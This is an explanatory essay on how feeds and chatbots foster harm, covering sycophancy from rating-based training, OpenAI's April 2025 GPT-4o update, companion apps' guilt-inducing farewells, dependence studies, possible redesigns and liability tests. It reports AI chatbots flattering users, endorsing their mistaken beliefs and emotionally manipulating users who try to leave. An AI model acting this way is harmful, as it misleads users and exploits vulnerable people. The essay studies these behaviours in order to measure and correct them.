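Experiments on feeds mostly rearrange posts that other people wrote. With a chatbot, the company's own model writes every reply, so the company affects what users read at every stage, from the first human ratings of replies to the end of a conversation. Critics blame chatbots in particular for sycophancy and for dependence, in which someone relies on a chatbot more than they want to and struggles to cut down. The two seem to arise largely at different stages, although people often assume that flattery causes dependence.

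### Why raters prefer agreement

Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner because she was tired, and asks whether that was fair. The chatbot could reply that she was right to look after herself, or that her sister probably felt hurt and would welcome a call. If raters usually choose the first kind of reply, a company that trains on their choices will get a chatbot that takes Maya's side.

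Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made the classic case for this explanation in 2023, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five leading assistants. In existing ratings, they also found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the explanation again at Meta with a stricter definition of sycophancy. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so they used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies.

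| Who gave the ratings | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the part of users (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Raters' preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. That is a fair description of the averages, but the 23.4-point gap is large, and it appears in the same kind of case as Maya's question.

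A possible reason is that visitors to Chatbot Arena rate replies to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) Raters may find an agreeable reply kinder, even when they think the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake and think the reply is correct. The second reason should be most common when people rate replies to their own questions, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic chatbots. The Chatbot Arena figure fits their conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

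Companies often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check can't remove a bias that raters share from working under the same conditions.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a company trains a model on it. In the idealised version of this training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the chance of each reply changes according to

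new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

where *r* is the reward model's score for the reply and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45 raised to the power β.

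| Training pressure (β) | Agreement if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Agreement if 55% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

These invented numbers show why the direction of raters' preference can matter more than its size. Real scores also vary within each group, and under strong training pressure a few very high-scoring replies that agree with the user can outweigh a general preference for replies that correct the user.

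To test whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken hint from the user to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the results more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on ratings therefore teaches a model to correct many mistakes but makes it more likely to accept a large minority of them.

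Two of the explanations for harm combine here. The ratings misrepresent what users would want on reflection, and optimising for them magnifies the error, even though nobody involved wants to build a chatbot that flatters users.

The same problem can arise without human raters. Many companies now have one model grade another's replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write such criteria for 20 appealing values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for "social harmony" still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on criteria like these, a small Meta model agreed with users inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values they expected to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values could raise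 or lower the rate. So a company could plausibly make its chatbot more sycophantic by asking for kindness, but probably not by much.

### Whether users like being flattered

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that every poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

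The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

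The comparison chatbot, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may have preferred the sycophantic one because the other's replies were so harsh. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, the critical replies followed the forum's own reasoning, and the difference in willingness to return was again 13%. But those replies also told people they were in the wrong, and neither experiment included a reply that took Maya's tiredness seriously and still suggested calling her sister. Both experiments recorded whether people said they would return but did not track whether they came back.

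Participants described the sycophantic and critical chatbots as "objective" and "fair" about equally often. People who ask for advice usually want an outside opinion, and these participants thought the sycophantic chatbot had given them one. Their high ratings are therefore a poor guide to what they would have wanted if they had known it would side with them whatever they had done.

### The GPT-4o update

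Once a chatbot is in use, the person who rates a reply is nearly always the person who asked the question. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated chatbot flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI rewrote the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

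The thumbs ratings were one of several changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o, which also affected memory and added more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

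Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company launched the new version because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times gave a more detailed account in November 2025, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the copy published by Khaleej Times, four employees say that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees say the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy.

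OpenAI said in its post-mortem that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch, but it is unclear whether the managers who approved it had heard. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further, saying management approved the release to prioritise engagement metrics. This may be a harsher description of the same decision, since the "positive signals" OpenAI cites came from a test that included usage patterns.

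The episode is good evidence of negligence, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and still had no launch test for it. It may also be evidence that OpenAI knew the update was sycophantic. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI expected the update to hurt people, and the company withdrew it within days even though it had performed better on return visits. Meta's internal warnings about its addictive-like features, by contrast, go back to 2018.

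The April update cannot explain all of ChatGPT's flattery. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

### What the chatbot knows about the user

A company can also make a trained model more sycophantic by giving it information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of such agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was probably the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile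 from the message.

The users and profiles were synthetic, so the 7 points can't be read as an estimate for real products with memory. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

Differences between the models were much larger than the effect of the profile. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Developers probably used human or automated feedback to train all 14, so a company can evidently train on feedback and still build a chatbot that rarely flatters. Models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user's wording signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement (34.2%) than when it signalled openness (14.0%).

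### Chats without an ending

Flattery makes a conversation pleasant, but other parts of a chatbot's design determine how easily a person can leave it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions", and another that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Follow-up questions keep a chat going roughly as autoplay keeps a person watching a series, though a good listener would ask them too.

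The problem is more serious with AI companions, chatbots offered as a friend, partner or character. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that these relationships have no natural endpoint. A companion is available for as long as the company runs it, whereas a human friend may move away or get busy. Some users of the companion app Replika have described feeling guilty about abandoning their companion.

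*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, analysed 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly two-fifths of them, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving. In experiments with American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so a company that used them might lose users in the long run. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study began avoiding such apps after learning about manipulative goodbyes.

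Auditing a chatbot's replies can't establish why it discourages users from leaving. The model may have learned to do this from fiction, training for engagement may have rewarded it, or the company may have asked for it. Knox and colleagues list training data, badly chosen objectives and commercial incentives among the possible causes of such traits, and present the links as hypotheses for others to test. Some discouragement also comes from outside the model. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users tried to delete their accounts on Character.AI, a large companion service, a notice warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". Somebody at the company presumably wrote or approved that line, so it is better evidence of the company's purpose than anything a chatbot improvised.

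### Who becomes dependent

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Where the type was clear, 125 entries were about role-play in invented worlds, 86 about attachment to a chatbot as a companion, and 13 about endlessly seeking information. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described trying and failing to cut down, the symptom that most clearly matches compulsive use. The researchers searched for people who felt addicted, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is.

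The researchers think people got hooked because they could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. Agreeableness appeared as a contributing feature in only 13 of the 86 companion cases. Role-players tended to write about the stories they could create, and 22 of them mentioned being able to customise everything. People may not think to mention flattery, so these counts are probably low. Even so, someone who spends all day writing adventures with a favourite television character could be hooked on a chatbot that never flatters anyone.

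The product does what its users ask so well that some of them lose interest in other things, which makes this kind of dependence hard to blame on a trick or a faulty measure. Users' circumstances matter too. In 22 of the role-play cases, people described a history of maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. One said that the daydreaming had long been a problem but that Character.AI had made it far more intense.

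Circumstances mattered just as much to the people Vecchione and colleagues followed. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, and another couldn't afford $200 for a session. Others were isolated or didn't want to burden their friends. Most had started by using a chatbot for work or study and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. Many saw the risks but continued because they had nothing better. One man who had built a romantic companion described "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back from several hours at a time.

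Vecchione and colleagues blame both the shortage of care and products optimised for engagement. Their interviews are strong evidence for the first cause, which people can report from experience, and weaker evidence for the second, because participants could see the follow-up questions but not the reasons for them. As with autoplay and lonely users, some cases may require both causes.

### Trials of chatbot use

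OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, which MIT's Cathy Fang and colleagues reported in 2025. Some participants typed to ChatGPT, and others talked with a version that had either a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable by the end.

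However, the researchers let people choose how long to chat, so those who were already struggling may have chatted more. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether they would have done better without it. The features the researchers randomised had smaller and more mixed effects.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested a chatbot's personality more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also from 2025. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to behave like someone who wants a bond with the user. In trials with a total of 3,532 participants, they randomly assigned people to versions with different strengths of this trait. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. After a month,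 people still showed signs of wanting the chatbot, but using it had not discernibly improved their psychological or social health.

Psychologists distinguish wanting something, the pull to go back to it, from liking it, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can crave something they no longer enjoy much. Return visits measure wanting. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, the most attractive setting also created the most attachment. If the same is true elsewhere, a company that tested several personalities and kept the most popular would tend to choose the one that creates the most attachment.

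### By-product or business decision

ChatGPT users explain its flattery in different ways. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users saw flattery as a side effect of training on ratings. Others called it a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, and a few blamed users for rewarding it. One pointed to standing instructions for GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI used new instructions to tone down the April update, which suggests that such wording matters, although whoever wrote the "vibe" instruction may have wanted only a natural conversation.

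Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued constant validation, and some credited it with saving their lives. Companies that supply this validation are partly meeting a demand. OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025, months after the rollback.

Critics who extend the business-decision theory from feeds to chatbots need to adjust it. A chatbot company funded by subscriptions, like a paid streaming service, earns nothing extra from a longer session, and longer conversations cost it more to run. It therefore has little reason to prolong a chat but a strong reason to make people want to come back. This fits the reports that HH won partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. Advertising strengthens the reason to prolong chats, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026.

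Companies also have more control over what a chatbot says than over what appears in a feed. Facebook can rank an angry post lower, but a user wrote it. OpenAI's model wrote every flattering reply in April 2025, and the company replaced that model for everyone in about a day. It is therefore harder for a company to blame users for a chatbot's flattery, or to excuse leaving it in place once staff have noticed it.

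Companies differ in what they say they optimise for. Meta openly tuned its AI characters for engagement. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it didn't measure success by time spent, but did pay attention to whether people returned, as a sign that the product was useful. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency and care among the values OpenAI's models should follow. Such statements are weak evidence of what a company rewards in training, because OpenAI's earlier rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update.

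Character.AI, the service with the deletion notice, faced the best-known lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, died by suicide, and other families later sued too. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the product had caused the deaths. The company declared bankruptcy that October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The bankruptcy suggests that devoted users don't guarantee a profit when every conversation costs money to run, though the lawsuits may have hurt the company as much as the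 running costs did.

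## Redesigning the systems under each account

A redesign can work as intended and still leave the harm in place if it addresses the wrong cause. Suppose Maya's video app starts asking her which videos she likes and ranks by her answers. If the old feed kept her up with arguments she never wanted, she will see fewer of them and may get to bed earlier. If autoplay kept her up, she may stay up just as late watching better videos. If a year of arguments has given her a taste for them, she will ask for more. And if she is awake because she has no job to get up for, she may enjoy the new feed more but still stay up as late.

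### Relying on considered choices

When a system has wrongly inferred what people want, the easiest fix is to change the weights on data the company already has. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute guide for platforms and policymakers, sorts users' actions partly by how much thought they take. Liking a video without watching most of it is impulsive, while bookmarking it or changing a setting is more deliberate. The guide recommends that feeds rely more on deliberate actions, though the two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. It acknowledges that a long comment may be an impulsive rant, and it counts long watch time as deliberate, which is doubtful when someone is watching late at night with autoplay on.

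Surveys give clearer information, but each one reaches only a few people, so a company trains a model to guess how everyone else would have answered. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta did this for a large video feed.

1. After randomly chosen videos, the app asks some users how likely they are to return for more posts like the one they just saw.
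2. The researchers weight the answers so that the people who responded resemble users as a whole.
3. They train a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. Its inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of behaviour, details of the video and any negative feedback.
4. The ranking system adjusts each video's score according to *p*.

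The adjustment follows a simple rule:

- if *p* > 0.76, new score = old score + α
- if *p* < 0.38, new score = old score − β(0.38 − *p*)
- otherwise, the score stays the same.

Engineers choose α and β. In an example with invented scores, the rule can reverse the order of a feed when α is 0.1 and β is 0.5.

| Video | Old score | *p* | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 0.75 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
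| Dance clip | 0.68 | 0.50 | None | 0.68 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.70 |

In a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system, except that users rate how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb labelled a video a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

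These results are good evidence that Meta had been misreading people's interests and that correcting the mistake did not reduce engagement. They provide no evidence that anyone spent their time better, because neither survey asked users whether they wanted to be watching videos at that hour at all.

Bakhshi and colleagues also tested a question that comes closer, asking users whether the video was worth their time. Without any survey answers, their model predicted who would come back the next day with 78% accuracy. Adding answers about returning raised this to 83%, while adding answers about "worth your time" left it at 78%. They take this as a reason to prefer the question about returning. But a person who has repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app might truthfully answer that they are very likely to be back, and a company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits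 will tend to drop the ones that measure something else.

### What people leave out of their answers

Predicting survey answers is difficult. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven platforms, one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording of the question also matters, because "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good videos from very good ones.

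Users who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, a problem that *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* examines in a large commercial recommender. Suppose half of an app's users are glad of the time they spend on it and half regret it, but 4% of the glad users answer surveys and only 2% of the others do. Two-thirds of the answers will then come from glad users. Weighting can correct for this if the two groups differ in age, country or past activity, but not if regret itself is the only reason some users answer less often.

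Answers can also be aspirational. Maya might ask for lectures on economics and skip every one. Ranking by her request would give her a worse feed, and she might reasonably leave for an app that ignored such requests. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which someone with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos. Following the request may harm them, but overriding it means the company has decided it knows better.

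Asking people afterwards helps with some of this. Maya may be glad the next morning that the feed ignored her plan. Moehring and colleagues suggest surveying people about regret and loss of self-control to check whether a feed gives them what they want in the long run. Such surveys collect too few responses to rank individual posts, but they can show that a whole version of the feed is failing to do this.

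### Compass

Most people never change their feed settings, and those who do tend to forget about them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tries to solve this with a browser extension that brings the settings into the YouTube Shorts feed. A user writes a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model describes each upcoming video from its title, other details and three thumbnails, and the extension measures how similar the description is to the preference. When the match is uncertain, it prompts the user. It also suggests new preferences, for instance after the user dislikes a video.

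The Compass extension hides videos that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them. YouTube's recommender treats this as the user's own behaviour and adjusts its recommendations. If that isn't enough, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

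Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people for ten days and gave seven others a version they had to manage themselves. Videos matching a "See More" preference made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other seven made one refinement in total. One of the seven forgot about the extension.

Some of the increase in matching videos comes directly from inserting them. More importantly, participants were asked to use the feed in half-hour sessions, so the study couldn't show whether a better feed would have let them stop sooner. They mostly wrote preferences about topics and seldom about compulsive use. One participant liked that Compass "still gives you that nice dopamine rush", which is consistent with a feed that has learned someone's tastes but is no easier to stop using.

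### Changing what the system is rewarded for

If optimisation is the cause, better information about users could increase the harm, since a system with better information about Maya has more ways to influence her. The fix would then be to change the objective, but as Stray and colleagues point out, engineers who stop optimising for engagement have to specify what to optimise for instead.

Carroll and colleagues keep engagement but add two terms that penalise influence:

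objective = *E*(current tastes) + ν₁*E*(original tastes) + ν₂*E*(natural tastes)

*E* is the engagement value of what the user chose, judged by the tastes in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the extra terms. "Natural" tastes are those the user would have developed with a feed that recommended at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Nobody can observe these tastes, so the method trains a model on past choices and uses it to simulate how tastes would change under different recommenders. A company could use these simulations to look for unwanted influence before launch.

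In the earlier example with Maya, two tipping arguments brought 1.2 clicks and two photos brought 1.0. By her original tastes, the arguments were worth only 0.6 and the photos 1.0. With ν₁ at 1 and ν₂ at 0, the arguments score 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and the photos score 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, so the system shows her photos. With ν₂ still at 0, it does so for any ν₁ above 0.5.

Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight and tested the resulting recommender on simulated users. The table compares it with the two unpenalised recommenders from their simulation, because shortening the horizon is another possible fix.

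| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Shortening the horizon reduced engagement by 24% and recovered only a little of what users had originally valued. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% and recovered much more. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree.

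The penalty has a drawback for users too, because it also discourages changes they would welcome. A music service trained this way would be less likely to introduce anyone to jazz. The penalty also doesn't affect the company's A/B tests, so selecting among versions could bring the influence back, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A long-term holdout can detect this. The company keeps a random group of users on an old version of the product while everyone else gets the updates, then compares the two groups. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to start a new holdout each year, keep that group's version unchanged for at least 12 months, and publish the results. The comparison would cover how many people still use the product daily after one, six and twelve months, what they say about their experience, and measures of harm such as well-being.

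The length of a holdout matters because in three past cases, a two-week test would have favoured the version that people eventually used less. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken the holdout group's. Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Facebook's year-long notification test followed the same pattern.

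Holdouts can't measure the effect of a feature that both groups already have, such as autoplay introduced five years ago. Effects on well-being are also hard to detect because they are small, typically below 0.05 standard deviations in the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers from each group. If only 1.2% of people answer, as on MovieLens, it has to ask more than half a million people in each group.

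Moehring and colleagues warn that a company could also cheat by neglecting the holdout group's version, for instance by not retraining its models, so that the live product looks good by comparison. They want independent auditors to check for this. Even if the company runs the holdout honestly, the survey questions about regret matter more than the count of daily users, because that count includes people who are dependent on the product.

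### Restoring stopping points and changing defaults

None of these methods will help much if the harm comes from design features, as when someone can't stop watching because the next video starts by itself. Platforms can change these features by ending the feed after a set number of posts, leaving autoplay off unless the user turns it on, and delivering low-value notifications in batches.

Changing a setting's default affects far more people than merely offering the setting. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn hiding on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The other 65% brought them back, so people who care about a feature can still have it when it is off by default. For about 34% of people, the default Meta chose determined whether they saw like counts.

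A company can also weaken a stopping point after introducing it. In 2018 Instagram began telling users when they had seen every recent post from the accounts they followed. In 2020 it started placing suggested posts below that message. If a company keeps launching whatever lengthens sessions in tests, its engineers will eventually find a way around any stopping point that works.

Similarly, sending fewer notifications can reduce annoyance while doing little about compulsive use. Meta (2022) describes a model that Instagram used to choose notifications by how much each would change a user's activity, whereas an older model had predicted clicks. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. People who would have opened the app anyway received fewer unnecessary notifications, but the remaining ones were those most likely to draw in people who would otherwise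 have stayed away.

### When circumstances are part of the cause

Redesigning an app won't find Maya a job, but it can protect the users who are most vulnerable to it. The main difficulty is that these users barely show up in an average. Suppose 95 users see one unhealthy diet video a week and five see twenty each. Removing the single video from the 95 cuts the total almost as much as removing all twenty from the five, although it probably does much less good. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the most exposed 5% of users. Such a target requires only a record of who sees the most of this content, so nobody has to be diagnosed.

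### Repairing chatbots

For sycophancy, the most direct repair is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's mistake. In the earlier example, 55% of raters preferred agreement with a false belief, which gave agreeing replies a lead of about 0.2 in the reward model. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for those replies removes the lead. The chatbot then keeps agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before training, however strongly training optimises the reward. Reducing agreement below 30% takes a larger penalty. The penalty must apply only when the user is wrong, or the chatbot will learn to contradict people who are right. The method therefore depends on another model to judge when the user is wrong.

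OpenAI used a related method for GPT-5. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On its own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Newer models can evidently flatter much less, though the wide spread among the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested suggests that not every developer has achieved this. However, many users complained about losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

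Reducing flattery won't do much for someone hooked on inventing adventures with a television character. To address that kind of dependence, companies need to change features, for example by letting a conversation end without another question, and run tests before launch. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such tests usefully check whether a chatbot's replies encourage unhealthy attachment, but a chatbot could pass and still be very hard to give up. To find out, a company would need to run something like Kirk and colleagues' month-long trials, randomly assigning people to different versions and then asking who had tried to cut down and failed. Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters were too short for that, and Meta counted heavier use as success.

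### Who pays for the repair

Several of these repairs also helped the companies' business. Meta's survey model raised engagement, and YouTube's viewers came back after the tabloid videos fell in the rankings. Where the harm comes from misread preferences, companies probably only need to be more patient, because a feed full of things people don't want is bad for both users and the business.

Lost use is much less likely to return after autoplay is removed. Netflix viewers without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, and nothing in that experiment suggests that their viewing would have recovered. The published successes are also a skewed sample, since a company has little reason to keep or write about a change that permanently cut use by a tenth. Moehring and colleagues think that misaligned incentives, more than technical barriers, explain why better feeds are so rare. They want platforms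 to publish the measures they use to judge product teams, because engineers whose bonuses depend on time spent will keep finding ways to increase it. They also want auditors to check those measures, because a company could publish one set and base bonuses on another.

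## Liability and regulation: intent, knowledge or effect

Fines and damages can change a company's incentives by making a harmful feature cost more than it earns. Whether a court or regulator can impose them depends on what has to be proved, so the dispute over causes matters in practice. Managers who designed an app to be hard to put down may have recorded that intent in a memo. No such memo will exist if a ranking model learned to produce the same effect by itself, so a law that requires proof of intent can't be applied to the harm.

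### Three legal tests

Some claims depend on the company's state of mind. To prove fraud, a claimant generally has to show that the company knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Malice in California requires an intention to injure or a conscious disregard of the danger. Some consumer laws require less proof. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable people even if the company believed it.

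To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the harm was foreseeable, that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently, and that the company's carelessness contributed to the harm. The claimant doesn't have to show that the company intended the harm or knew it would happen. A rule based on effects requires only that the system caused the harm, whatever anyone knew or could have known.

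Suppose a video app's ranking system shows Ines, a 15-year-old recovering from an eating disorder, more and more dieting videos because she watches them to the end. Within a month they make up half her feed, and she relapses. No engineer chose this, and nobody at the company knows it is happening. A year later, a staff researcher finds the same pattern in the feeds of 100,000 teenagers and tells the managers, who don't change the ranking.

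| Test | Before the discovery | After the managers know |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or malice | Fails, because nobody knew | Can succeed if they consciously disregarded the danger or lied to parents about it |
| Negligence | Succeeds if a careful company would have checked | Succeeds if there was a reasonable fix |
| Effect | Succeeds if the feed made Ines ill | Succeeds if the feed made Ines ill |

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence in 1947. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a company's feed causes 100 extra eating disorders a year, at a loss of $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. An audit would have cost $300,000, and a careful company would have estimated a one-in-five chance of harm this large. The expected loss was therefore $1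 million, more than the cost of the audit, so the company should have done one. Once it knows about the harm, limiting dieting videos is also clearly worthwhile if that would prevent every case at a cost of $2 million in lost advertising.

With only ten cases a year, the total loss is $500,000. The audit is now worth $100,000, and the limit costs four times the harm it prevents. By Hand's formula, the company is therefore never negligent, even after it learns that ten teenagers a year are falling ill. Under a rule based on effects, it would still be liable for all ten cases. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why a company can know about a harm without being negligent.

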